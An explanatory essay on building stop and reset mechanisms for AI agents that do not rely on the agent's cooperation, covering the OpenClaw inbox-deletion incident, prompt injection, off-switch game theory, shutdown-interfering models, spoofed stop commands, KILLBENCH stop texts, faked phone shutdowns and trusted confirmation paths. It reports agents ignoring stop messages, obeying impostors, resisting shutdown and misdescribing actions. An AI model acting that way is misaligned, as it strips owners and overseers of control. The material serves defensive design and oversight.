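# Off-switches and resets that do not depend on the AI system they stop

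## Why a stop command should not pass through the agent it stops

An off-switch ends a machine's activity. A reset ends it and then starts the machine again from a known condition. Both are routine to design for most machines, but an AI agent makes the design more complicated. An agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions such as sending messages, buying goods or running other software, as well as producing text. Some people also see, type, communicate or operate other systems through an agent. The user of such an *integrated agent* may have to go through it to reach its off-switch.

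Meta's Muse comes close to the description. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, and people write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Muse runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre) rather than on the phone. The machine has its own browser and files, and it keeps running when the app is closed (Heaney, 2026, *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent*). From there Muse sends email, books travel, makes phone calls, pays with single-use virtual cards, schedules jobs for later and hands work to subagents. In late September Meta promised to bring it to smart glasses "in the coming months". The wearer will say "Hey Muse", make a request, and hear back when the task is finished. Meta also announced a keychain-sized device for talking to Muse and an email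 address for each person's agent (Fried, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*).

Suppose someone wears glasses with an agent of this general design, which also runs their phone and accounts. (This example is hypothetical and describes no known fault in Muse.) The wearer notices the agent buying the wrong thing and says "switch off". A microphone picks up the sound, and software turns it into text. The text travels over the phone's connection to the virtual machine, where it joins the agent's other input, along with the shop's web page, some recent emails and the original request. The model then has to output an instruction to stop, but it could misinterpret the command, which might refer to the glasses, the purchase, the agent or a lamp. Even if the model interprets it correctly, the program around the model still has to act on that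 output and stop the subagents and scheduled jobs too. Finally, the agent itself generates the report, spoken in the wearer's ear, that everything is off.

A wearer who doubts the agent has few independent ways to check on it or stop it. Closing the app leaves the virtual machine running, the phone's screen shows the agent's account of what it is doing, and complaints to customer support go through an email account the agent operates. A stalled process or a weak mobile signal would be enough to keep a stop command from getting through, even if the agent were not hostile.

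### The six steps of a stop

The sketch went wrong in several places at once, and it helps to separate them. Any stop, on any machine, has six steps.

1. Someone, or some instrument, notices the problem. The user of an integrated agent may know only what the agent displays.
2. A *trigger* starts the stop. It is an act or an event, such as a button press or an expired timer.
3. The signal travels along a *delivery path*, which means everything between the trigger and the part that does the stopping. For the glasses this took in a microphone, speech software, a phone, a network and the agent.
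4. An *actuator* does the stopping. Power relays, breakers and reset lines are actuators.
5. The person gets *confirmation*: evidence that the stop happened, from a source that the stopped system does not control. A lamp wired to the motor's supply qualifies. The voice in the wearer's ear does not.
6. The system restarts in a known state, or stays off until someone can vouch for the state it will restart in.

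A stop can fail at any one of these six points even if the other five work. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked red button until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Even in a case this easy, with a visible hazard, a labelled button and no permission needed, the people nearest the button did not trigger the stop. Stopping can also do harm. An escalator that halts without warning can injure the people on it. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut the process down in a set order. An actuator that cuts everything at once is therefore not always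 the right one.

Lawmakers have mostly focused on the middle of the list. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Perez points out that the Act leaves open who may press the button, on what evidence, and when the system may run again. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to resume.

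Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly four out of five. Where a stop had been possible in principle, cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority to use one, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means. The proportions are rough, because two language models classified the incidents, under a protocol Perez had fixed beforehand, and only reported incidents were included. Even so, for agents, a clearer rule about who may order a stop would often have failed for lack of a working switch.

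### In-band and out-of-band control

The weakness in the glasses example is mainly in the third step, the delivery path. Telephone engineers faced a version of this problem sixty years ago. Control is *in-band* when commands travel over the same path as the controlled system's ordinary traffic, and *out-of-band* when they travel over a separate path that works regardless of what that system does.

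In the 1960s, AT&T's switches took commands as tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free. The security writer Schneier, in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, credits the phone hacker John Draper with noticing that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right note. Other people imitated the tones that signalled falling coins or the ones used by repair equipment. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but as long as the switches accepted commands on the voice line, anyone who could make the right tones could issue them. The problem was fixed only when Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel, so that tones from callers no longer had any effect.

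Schneier retells the story because language models have the old telephone network's defect. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence in an email or on a web page can act as a command. Security researchers call deliberately exploiting this *prompt injection*. Developers can block any particular trick once they know of it, but Schneier sees no way to block the whole class. They also can't copy AT&T's cure inside the model, because a model is useful only if its input changes what it does. Schneier wrote this in 2024 and expected that somebody would one day find a way to separate instructions from the other text.

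When a stop command reaches an agent as a few more words among thousands, the agent may misread or overlook it, as an agent running on the OpenClaw software did with its owner's stop messages in 2026. The agent may also obey a false command, which arrives in the same form as a real one. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. Making an agent more obedient to stop messages would not help that owner, so the command needs a path that strangers cannot write to.

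The telephone example is only a partial model for off-switches. Signaling System 7 kept callers away from the controls of a working switch, but an off-switch has to work on a system that may have crashed. If a separate "stop" line ends in software on the same virtual machine as the agent, the line will not work when that machine freezes. So the actuator and the confirmation signal also have to be separate from that machine.

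### A willing agent and an independent switch

Some researchers try to make the agent willing to be stopped, by designing or training it to comply with a stop and to have no reason to prevent one. Others try to make the switch work whatever the agent does. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line between how developers build a system and how people monitor and intervene in it afterwards. They note that where the line falls depends on what counts as part of the system, so an external filter could belong to either the design or the controls.

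The best-known theoretical work on whether an agent will let itself be switched off is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. It starts from computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. In the game, an assistant can take some action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The action is worth *u* to the person and the same to the assistant, but the assistant does not know *u*. Acting at once yields the average of *u*, and switching off yields zero. If the assistant waits, a rational person who knows *u* allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it otherwise, which yields the average of max(*u*, 0). Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the action might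 turn out either good or bad. If *u* is equally likely to be +10 or −10, acting is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth 5. The assistant leaves the switch alone because the person's decision reflects information that the assistant lacks.

Much depends on the person knowing *u*. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption in 2025. In their main example a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth nothing:

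| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the pair earn 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, they average 1.75. So an assistant that has exactly the same interests as the perfectly rational person it works for bypasses the off-switch half the time, and both are better off.

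The obvious repair is to let the person and the assistant communicate. This works if either can tell the other everything it has observed, since the better-informed party can then make the decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or adding a limited channel of communication, can lead the assistant to wait less often. Their results describe optimal play in a small model where asking has no downside, and they do not predict what any particular product will do. Still, an integrated agent is a natural case of unequal knowledge, since it may have read the inbox and forty web pages when its user has read only the agent's summary.

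*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is to do useful work. The developer puts the AI inside two nested enclosures, with a simple shutdown button just outside the inner one. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, so that any AI capable enough to be dangerous can get out of it. Like a boiler's safety valve, which opens at a set pressure, the button shuts down an AI that is capable enough to reach it, while a less capable AI stays inside and does the useful work.

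Conitzer says this has four requirements. The developer must have foreseen every dangerous capability and provided a way for an AI with any of them to reach the button. Capabilities must not rise so suddenly that they skip the warning stage. The AI must press the button at once, without first rearranging the world to ensure its shutdown. After a shutdown, people must refrain from building something stronger or moving the button further away. Conitzer also worries that people might depend on such a system for years before it reached the button.

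The strongest argument for relying on an agent's willingness to stop is that a switch acts in one place, while an agent may be active in many. Muse already has subagents and scheduled jobs, and cutting power to one machine does not stop a task that has moved to another. A willing agent could shut all of these down itself, in a sensible order, without leaving a payment half made. It would also have no motive to persuade its user that a stop was unnecessary, and a relay cannot protect against such persuasion. Russell's argument suggests that an unwilling and very capable agent would act before anyone reached for the switch, in which case the quality of the switch would hardly matter.

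A stop command should not depend on the agent's cooperation, because an independent switch is far easier to test than an agent's willingness to stop. An engineer can press a button, measure whether current still flows, and repeat the test after the developer replaces the model. Conitzer concedes that a trained system may appear to pursue the right objective but do so only within the range of the evaluations. In controlled experiments that Perez reviews, some models have interfered with their own shutdown. Perez concludes that instructions and training cannot reliably ensure that an agent stops, and that stopping it must rest on controls it cannot "alter, disable, or circumvent".

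Even if the first group succeeds completely and every agent is willing to stop, the independent switch is still worth having, because a willing agent can obey only a command that reaches it. The speech software may crash, the network may drop, or the process that reads messages may hang while the one that spends money keeps running. An intruder who has taken over the account can block the owner's messages, and text planted in an email can redirect an agent that means no harm.

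A good switch makes up for a good deal of uncertainty about the agent, but only if somebody notices the trouble, and an integrated agent gives its user a poor view of what it is doing. The switch therefore needs to be paired with a source of evidence outside the agent and a *trusted path*, a link between the person and the trusted part of a computer that other software can neither imitate nor intercept. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Meta has put a second agent, Sentinel, alongside Muse to help keep it from doing things online that the user has not approved. A second agent may well catch the first one's mistakes, but as an off-switch it would be only as independent as its own link to an actuator. If the two agents shared a machine, one crash could disable both.

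When the agent runs in a distant data centre, the actuator could sit in the program that executes what the model produces, which Perez distinguishes from the model itself. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a conventional program that holds the account password sends the email. Whoever controls that program can revoke the password, close the account or cut the connection, whatever text the model is producing. The difficulty for the wearer of the glasses is that these controls may appear on a screen that the agent draws.

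## Stop messages sent to the agent itself in the OpenClaw incident of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that an AI agent had been deleting her email and that she could not stop it from her phone. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to its owner's computer and accounts. The United Nations University describes OpenClaw as a program that runs continuously in the background, where it reads files, sends email and executes commands. Owners send it messages through a chat app. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer.

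The blogger Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts with a description of her screenshot. Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, and it worked well. She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The real inbox was big enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter summary. This happens when the conversation and the emails the agent has read fill the limited space for text that a language model can take in at once. Yue wrote that her instruction to wait disappeared during compaction.

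The agent continued the clean-up. Its commands appeared in the chat as it ran them, and one included a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

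Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Yue, and later accounts differ on the details. The two posts that Willison reproduced don't give the number of lost emails. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts it at hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly "attempted to delete" them. Yue called the episode a rookie mistake and attributed it to compaction. Her diagnosis is plausible, and according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, several commenters thought an instruction given only in the chat was almost bound to get lost. They also told her that a plain "stop" would have worked, because OpenClaw's programmers had built that word in.

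### Where the stop failed

An undated change to the software, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, supports the commenters. Before the change, OpenClaw ended the run without consulting the model if the whole message was "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit", "interrupt" or the command "/stop". None of Yue's messages matched. If her copy had this list, "STOP OPENCLAW" went to the model, but "stop" alone would have ended the run.

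The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", both exact messages from Yue. It left out "do not do that", which OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists. A longer list of stop phrases helps, but someone watching their email disappear may well type "leave my inbox alone", which isn't on it.

The stop failed at the third of its six steps, the delivery path. Yue noticed the problem because the agent's commands were visible in the chat, and she triggered a stop within about a minute. Her message went from the phone through the chat service to OpenClaw on the Mac mini, but from there it could reach the actuator only through the model. The screenshot does not show whether the model received her messages and carried on, or had not yet received them. OpenClaw's current default setting delivers a message sent during a run at the next "model boundary",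 while other settings hold it until the run ends.

The actuator, the Mac mini's operating system, worked once Yue reached it. To confirm that the agent had stopped, she needed something like the computer's own list of running processes, because the agent's apology and its promise that this would not happen again were just more text from the model. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also wrote her rule into a memory file that survives compaction. That makes the rule harder to lose, but it still depends on the model following it. Ending the processes did not bring back any email, so the inbox would stay damaged even if the agent restarted cleanly.

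OpenClaw's documentation describes its stop words as "out-of-band". They bypass the model but still depend on the computer and the main OpenClaw program, called the Gateway. By default, OpenClaw handles the chat connections and the tool that runs commands on the same host, so the stop words would fail if that host froze. They end the current run, its queued messages and its subagents, but may leave background processes running. Under the current instructions, the owner ends a background process by asking the agent to do it.

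### Ending the process on the host

An agent program repeatedly sends the model the text so far, runs the command the model outputs and adds the result to the text. Like the spoken command to the glasses, a chat message only becomes part of the model's input, which in Yue's case also included a half-finished job of deleting old mail.

The operating system can end a process without going through that loop. A process is a running program to which the operating system has given memory and processor time. When the owner forces the process to end, the operating system takes both back, regardless of the model's output. The model may still be producing a command in a distant data centre, but the program on the Mac that would have carried it out is no longer running.

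A user can stop a program on a Mac or Linux machine in two ways. An ordinary termination request lets the program save its work first, but the program can also ignore it. A forced kill gives the program no chance to respond. The forced kill is better for an agent that is deleting things, even if it leaves a file half written. Neither method cancels a request that the email service has already received. A supervising program may restart the agent automatically, and an agent that can run commands may have started other processes, so there is good reason to end all of these processes, as Yue did.

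All Things How, a website of technical guides, distinguishes the chat command "/stop", which ends a session, from "openclaw gateway stop", which an owner types on the host to end the Gateway process. To check that the Gateway has stopped, the owner can try to connect to the address where it was listening, and the connection should be refused. If something still answers, another program is using the address, perhaps a second copy of OpenClaw. This test is better confirmation than a message from the agent, but it relies on the host's operating system. If the operating system has frozen, the owner needs a power button that works without it.

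Unlike Yue, who could run to her Mac mini, many owners could not reach the machine in person. OpenClaw also runs on rented Linux servers, and an owner with a second computer could end the process there through an encrypted remote login, without going through the chat or the model. The login depends on the network, the server's operating system and a key, and it is no use if the only copy of the key is on a laptop that the agent operates. The owner should set up the login and test it before giving the agent any work.

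The design of the agent software also affects what a remote owner can do. OpenClaw now describes most agent software as a single process that holds the agent's loop, chat connections, credentials and command line. Its own newer design keeps both a trusted Gateway and the credentials separate from the place where commands run. If the separation works in practice, the controls can keep working when a command freezes. The separation does not help when the Gateway is down and nobody can reach the host.

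### Agents that run on a company's servers

In February 2026, some agents still stopped when their user's computer did. Willison noted that scheduled tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent, ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open, and he hoped for a cloud version without that limit. The limit inconvenienced users, but it also meant that closing the laptop stopped the scheduled tasks.

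Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI launched these always-on agents on 29 September 2026 and that each has its own computer in the cloud. Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, work directly on the owner's laptop. Turning off the laptop ends only the agent's access to that laptop. The agent can still send messages and change files from the cloud, as Meta's Muse can. The owner can't physically reach the host, so the stop has to happen at OpenAI or at the services the agent uses.

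OpenAI has some controls of the first kind. Its monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern, and actions that might involve an account or share information must first pass an automatic review. Owners can open a dot's cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing. The *ChatGPT* help pages include guides to managing a dot's tasks and controls, the approvals it needs and disconnecting an app. For ChatGPT agent, a separate product, OpenAI advises users to stop a task immediately if something seems suspicious and to review app permissions regularly. A dot's owner can also set an app's permissions beforehand to reading only, low-risk actions or everything.

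All of these controls run on OpenAI's systems. They can be independent of the agent, but an owner who has lost access to the ChatGPT account cannot use them. The owner can instead revoke the agent's access at the service it is using. When someone connects a Google account to an agent, Google typically issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software sends with each request. If the owner signs in to Google and removes the agent from the list of connected apps, Google stops accepting the token, regardless of what the model outputs or whether OpenAI's stop button works. Some services keep accepting a short-lived token until it expires, so the agent may not lose access immediately.

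An agent that signed in through a browser may hold a live session instead of a token. The owner then has to sign out every session and change the password. The owner should do all of this on a device the agent does not operate, because an agent that controls the owner's laptop can also control the page with the "remove" button. The login code should also not go to an inbox the agent reads. A spare phone and a physical security key would meet both requirements. To confirm that the agent's access has ended, the owner can check the service's own record of recent activity, which the agent does not write.

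Revoking access cuts the agent off from one account at a time and leaves it running, so an owner who has connected twenty apps has to do it twenty times. Stopping the agent at the provider is much quicker when it works. An owner in a hurry should try that first and then revoke access to the accounts that matter most, usually email and anything that can spend money. Email comes early because other services send their password resets there.

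OpenAI says that Control Room, its central system for tracking research jobs, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), each job must request permission whenever it needs more output from a model. Once Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software that runs the model refuses the next request. The delay occurs because stored permissions take up to 35 seconds to clear, and OpenAI wants to reduce it to nearly zero.

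Control Room is also *fail-safe*, meaning that if it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests until the service returns. The model does not receive any of this as text to consider. However, Control Room does not undo a command the model has already issued, and it covers research jobs rather than Dots. OpenAI says its public services use a more centralised design with its own means of taking models down.

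### Stopping an agent through the text it reads

Some people cannot reach the host, the provider or the accounts. Suppose a shop finds an agent collecting customers' names and addresses from its website, but does not know where the agent runs or who owns it. The shop can block the connection, but the agent may move on to another shop. The shop also controls the text on its pages, which the agent has to read.

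Lee, Kim and Park built KILLBENCH to test whether such text can stop an agent. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* they gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks of eight kinds, from harassment to collecting personal data, on a closed set of test websites. They put a stop text on the second page each agent visited, so that every agent that had not already refused the task would see it. They tried four texts: a direct command to stop, a legal notice citing real computer-crime laws, a machine-optimised string of characters, and AutoGuard, a passage refined by automated search against several models. The agents used four mainstream models and one with its safety training removed.

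The main score excludes agents that refuse a harmful task before they see any stop text, because counting them would overstate the text's effect. If 40 of 100 agents refuse before seeing the text and 30 more halt after reading it, the score is 30 out of 60, or 50%. AutoGuard averaged 47.1%, the direct command 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. The best single result was 98%, for AutoGuard with agents that ran on the model Grok-4.3 and could also see images of the pages. Averaged over the four texts, the score ranged from 8.9% for Gemma4 to 46.2% for GPT-5.2.

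An agent's owner can also tell it in advance to ignore such texts. When the researchers did this, every text worked less well, and AutoGuard's success rate averaged 16.4%. This is a serious weakness in a switch meant for hostile agents. AutoGuard still halted 39% of agents whose models had their safety training removed, while the legal notice halted almost none.

Lee and colleagues also showed the texts to GPT-5.2 agents doing 250 legitimate tasks. The first column of figures in the table gives the share of all harmful runs that halted when the agent read the text. The total includes runs in which the agent had already refused.

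| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| Direct command | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| Optimised string | 6.12% | 48.39% |
| AutoGuard | 49.96% | 22.00% |

The direct command stopped about half of the harmful runs and nearly all of the legitimate work. AutoGuard was more selective, perhaps because its search favoured wording that led models to classify the task as illegitimate, but it still stopped almost three quarters of the legitimate tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that sites put such text only where the most harm could happen, such as on payment pages and bulk downloads.

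These rates would probably be lower on a real website, where an agent may skip the page or drop the text before the model reads it. Each test ran only once and measured whether the agent halted, not how much harm this prevented. Still, a method that works half the time is useful to the shop, which can use it without anyone's permission.

A stop message makes more sense when it comes from the agent's owner. An owner who wants everything stopped does not need to separate good tasks from bad ones, and the software can check who sent the message. The owner can type "stop" in a second from anywhere with a signal, and the message may let the agent finish tidily. It is a sensible first attempt if the owner does not wait long for it to work. In Yue's screenshot, which covers three minutes of messages, the agent was running commands throughout.

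## Faked phone shutdowns and the need for a screen and keys the agent cannot imitate

Most iPhone malware of the early 2020s did not survive a restart, so many security experts told people at risk to restart their phones regularly, according to The Record's *Threat actors can simulate iPhone reboots and keep iOS malware on a device*. In January 2022, researchers at the security firm ZecOps showed that malware could fake an entire restart, in a demonstration they called NoReboot. They described it in *Persistence without “persistence”* (2022), a post now on the website of the security company Jamf.

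The user of an infected iPhone pressed the usual buttons and dragged the slider to power it off. The screen went dark and stopped responding to touch, the phone no longer rang or vibrated, and nothing showed that the camera was on. But the phone was still running and connected to the internet, and researchers could watch and listen through its camera and microphone. When the user turned it "on" again, the Apple logo appeared and then the home screen, just as after a real restart. The core of the operating system had never stopped, and the malware was still there. iPhones have no fan and usually stay cool, so the user had few other ways to tell that it was still on.

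NoReboot broke two of the six steps of a stop at once, because the request to shut down and the evidence of a shutdown both passed through software that the attacker controlled. The trick only worked on a phone that the attacker had already broken into, and according to The Record, no malware was known to use anything like it at the time. An integrated agent would not need to break in if its maker had given it control of the screen and the keys.

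iPhones also have a forced restart, which the user starts with a sequence of button presses. ZecOps found no easy way to block it, because it works at a much lower level, apparently in the hardware. But the user is supposed to hold the last button until the Apple logo appears, and software can draw a logo. The researchers thought malware could in theory imitate a forced restart well enough for the user to let go too soon. Holding the button for longer should defeat this, if the user knows to do it. Apple had given a hardware actuator a confirmation that software could fake.

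In *Faking an iPhone Reboot* (2022), Schneier blamed the general move from physical controls to software ones. When a button actually cut the power, the Wi-Fi or the camera, the user could know it was off, but with software in between, Schneier wrote, "you can never be sure".

### Lights and switches wired outside software

ZecOps asked phone makers for a hardware indicator of whether the phone is on, and for similar indicators for the microphone and camera, according to CPS-VO's *Malware Can Fake iPhone Shutdown via 'NoReboot' Technique*. Apple has since introduced a better-protected dot that shows when an app is using the camera or microphone, first on the 2024 iPad Pro and then on the iPhone 16, according to BGR's *iPhone 16 Got A Big Privacy Upgrade That No One Was Expecting*. The dot does not show whether the phone itself is on.

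The MacBook Neo, a 2026 laptop, has the same kind of dot in place of a separate camera light. Apple says in *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* that it designed the laptop so that untrusted software cannot use the camera without lighting the dot, even if that software controls the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. In *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera Indicator* (2026), Daring Fireball reports the developer Guilherme Rambo's explanation that a small separate operating system, isolated on its own part of the chip, puts the dot directly on the screen hardware. Rambo considers this almost as secure as a wired light. The dot also covers the microphone, which a camera light does not.

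Schneier also praised the design, in *Apple’s Camera Indicator Lights* (2026), but a reader there objected that a dot on the main display is still in-band. Other content on the screen can disguise the dot, but not a separate lamp. The design is also hard for outsiders to check because Apple has not publicly documented the isolated part of the chip, according to heise online's *MacBook Neo*. The dot is a big improvement on one that ordinary software draws, but its security depends on Apple's software being correct, and a simple circuit would require less trust.

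Not every separate light is a simple circuit, though. The camera on MacBooks made until about 2008 had a hardware *interlock*, a device that physically prevents an action unless set conditions hold. It was meant to keep the camera from recording while its light was off. In *iSeeYou*, Brocker and Checkoway reported that an ordinary program, without an administrator's rights, could get around the interlock. They made no claim about later models. In a 2024 conference talk, *Lights Out*, the researcher Andrey Konovalov reported a similar weakness in a few older ThinkPad laptops. According to OSTechNix's *Malware can remotely disable webcam LED on ThinkPad X230*, he advises manufacturers to connect the light to the camera's power, so that the current that runs the camera also lights the lamp, with no settings in between for software to change.

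Apple's microphone disconnect comes close to this standard. According to Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect*, a sensor detects that the laptop's lid has closed and sends an electrical signal to a small logic circuit that nobody can reprogram. Within half a second, the circuit cuts either the microphone's data line or another line that the microphone needs to work. Neither macOS nor the firmware is involved. Apple did not do the same for the camera, on the grounds that a closed lid blocks its view.

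The disconnect works only when the user closes the laptop. Some laptops have a microphone switch or a sliding lens shutter that people can use while they work. A shutter is the easiest to trust because the user can see whether it covers the lens. An electrical switch can be misleading because it may only send a request to software. Another of Schneier's readers had a laptop with a sliding Wi-Fi switch that the manufacturer called a hardware switch. After installing Linux, the reader could turn the Wi-Fi on and off regardless of the switch's position.

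Anyone judging such a switch or light should therefore check what connects it to the part it controls or reports on. If the connection runs through a chip that accepts new instructions, even a physical switch is partly software.

### The trusted path

A light can show only one fact, so a person who wants to see what an agent is doing, and choose what to stop, needs a screen and some keys. The US Defense Department dealt with the problem of faked screens in 1985, when it published criteria for rating the security of computers. The criteria call the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a computer's security rules the *trusted computing base*. Everything else on the machine might be hostile. A person at a terminal could not easily tell whether the trusted computing base or some other program controlled the screen, because any program could draw a convincing request for a password.

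The criteria required a trusted path in the three highest of their seven classes. In class B2, the lowest of these, the path had to cover logging in, and only the user could start it. In B3 and A1, it had to be available whenever a person needed to be certain of reaching the trusted part of the system, for example to change a security level, and it had to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". Testers of these systems had to check that no unauthorised program could stop the trusted part from responding to other users. This would be a good test for an off-switch too, because a stop button is useless if the agent can keep the program behind it too busy to respond.

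Windows has a trusted path that most office workers have used. Ctrl+Alt+Del is a *secure attention key*, a key or combination that always calls up the trusted part of the system. With the help of Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon*, its operation can be broken down as follows:

1. When Windows starts, a system program called Winlogon registers Ctrl+Alt+Del before any application can claim it.
2. Winlogon creates separate desktops, including one for the user's programs and one for itself.
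3. The user presses the keys. Windows notifies Winlogon, whatever program is on the screen.
4. Winlogon switches the display to its own desktop, where the user's programs cannot draw.
5. The user types a password there. Someone who has already signed in gets other choices, such as signing out or shutting down.

A malicious program can still draw a perfect copy of the sign-in box, but pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete replaces it with the real one. This protects only people who press the keys every time and grow suspicious of a password box that appears before they do. Organisations can make Windows require the keys, and Microsoft's *Interactive logon* explains that they can also drop the requirement, without restarting the computer, to help people who find it hard to press three keys at once. Microsoft's table of defaults suggests that Windows requires the keys, but the forum guide *Enable or Disable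 Ctrl+Alt+Delete Secure Sign-in on Lock Screen in Windows 11* describes the requirement as off by default.

For an agent that runs as an ordinary program on a Windows laptop, this is a useful way to stop it. The agent cannot intercept the keys or draw over the screen that follows, and signing out from that screen ends the programs in the user's session. (An agent installed as a background service would carry on.)

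Microsoft once justified Ctrl+Alt+Del on the grounds that "only Windows responds" to it, but that is no reassurance if an agent controls Windows. Winlogon receives the key presses through other parts of Windows, and the operating system's own account has full access to the protected desktops, according to Microsoft's *Responsibilities of Winlogon*. On tablets, the combination is the power and volume-down buttons, and the start-up firmware and drivers (the programs that operate the hardware) are mainly responsible for reporting them to Windows, according to Microsoft's *How does Windows decide what instructions to provide for unlocking the PC?* (2022). An agent able to replace any of this software could change what the keys do, so it would be unwise to give an agent such access and then rely on Ctrl+Alt+Del to stop it.

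### Trusted screens and buttons on phones

Google built a trusted path for phones that was meant to work even if an attacker controlled the operating system. *Android Protected Confirmation* (Danisevskis, 2018) introduced it as a way to approve important transactions entirely outside Android. When a banking app needs approval for a large transfer, for example, the phone hands control to a small program in a protected area of the processor, which shows the details on a plain white screen. According to 9to5Google, the prompt appears beside the power button, which the user presses twice to confirm, or the user can press volume-up to cancel. If the user confirms, the phone sends the bank a cryptographic proof. While the prompt is on the screen, Android's kernel can neither alter the text nor fake the button presses, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation*.

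Android Protected Confirmation is close to what the user of an integrated agent needs, but few apps adopted it. According to OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a note on a change to Android's code, it was given up because each manufacturer had to write and maintain its own screen software for the protected area, which was expensive, and because app developers preferred less secure but more widely available methods. A later change, *Merge "Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"" into main*, by Bires, withdrew the deprecation, so the feature's future is unclear. The objection about cost is serious, though a stop screen could be much simpler than one that must display any transaction an app might propose.

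iPhones since the iPhone X have a physical connection from the side button to the Secure Enclave, a security processor separate from the main one. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* explains that a double press confirms an Apple Pay purchase in a way that even software in the kernel cannot fake. This proves *physical presence*, meaning that the command came from a person at the device and not from software. Chromebooks also require such proof before some security changes. However, the request to press the iPhone's button comes from the ordinary user interface, so the press shows that somebody was there, but not that they had read an honest description of what they were agreeing to.

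### Showing people the action they approve

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a risky command, and the agent itself usually writes the description that the person reads. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that a compromised agent can describe one action and run another. Weng proposes a standard called *Consent Integrity*, with four conditions:

- A trusted program, separate from the agent, works out what the action does from the action itself and shows that to the person.
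- The description includes everything important for security, such as where data will go and whether the action destroys anything for good.
- The description and the person's answer travel over a trusted path, so the agent cannot draw on the screen, cover it or answer the question itself.
- The approval is valid only for that exact action. If the agent substitutes another, it does not run.

The idea comes from digital signatures and from hardware wallets, small devices that show the details of a payment on their own screens before the owner approves it. Weng notes that agents are harder to handle because a computer command is often harder to describe than a payment. In one of Weng's examples, the agent's summary is "Apply the recommended editor settings", while the trusted program displays a warning that the command will run code from the internet. When the program cannot determine what a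 command does, it must report this and prompt the person for a decision instead of letting the command through.

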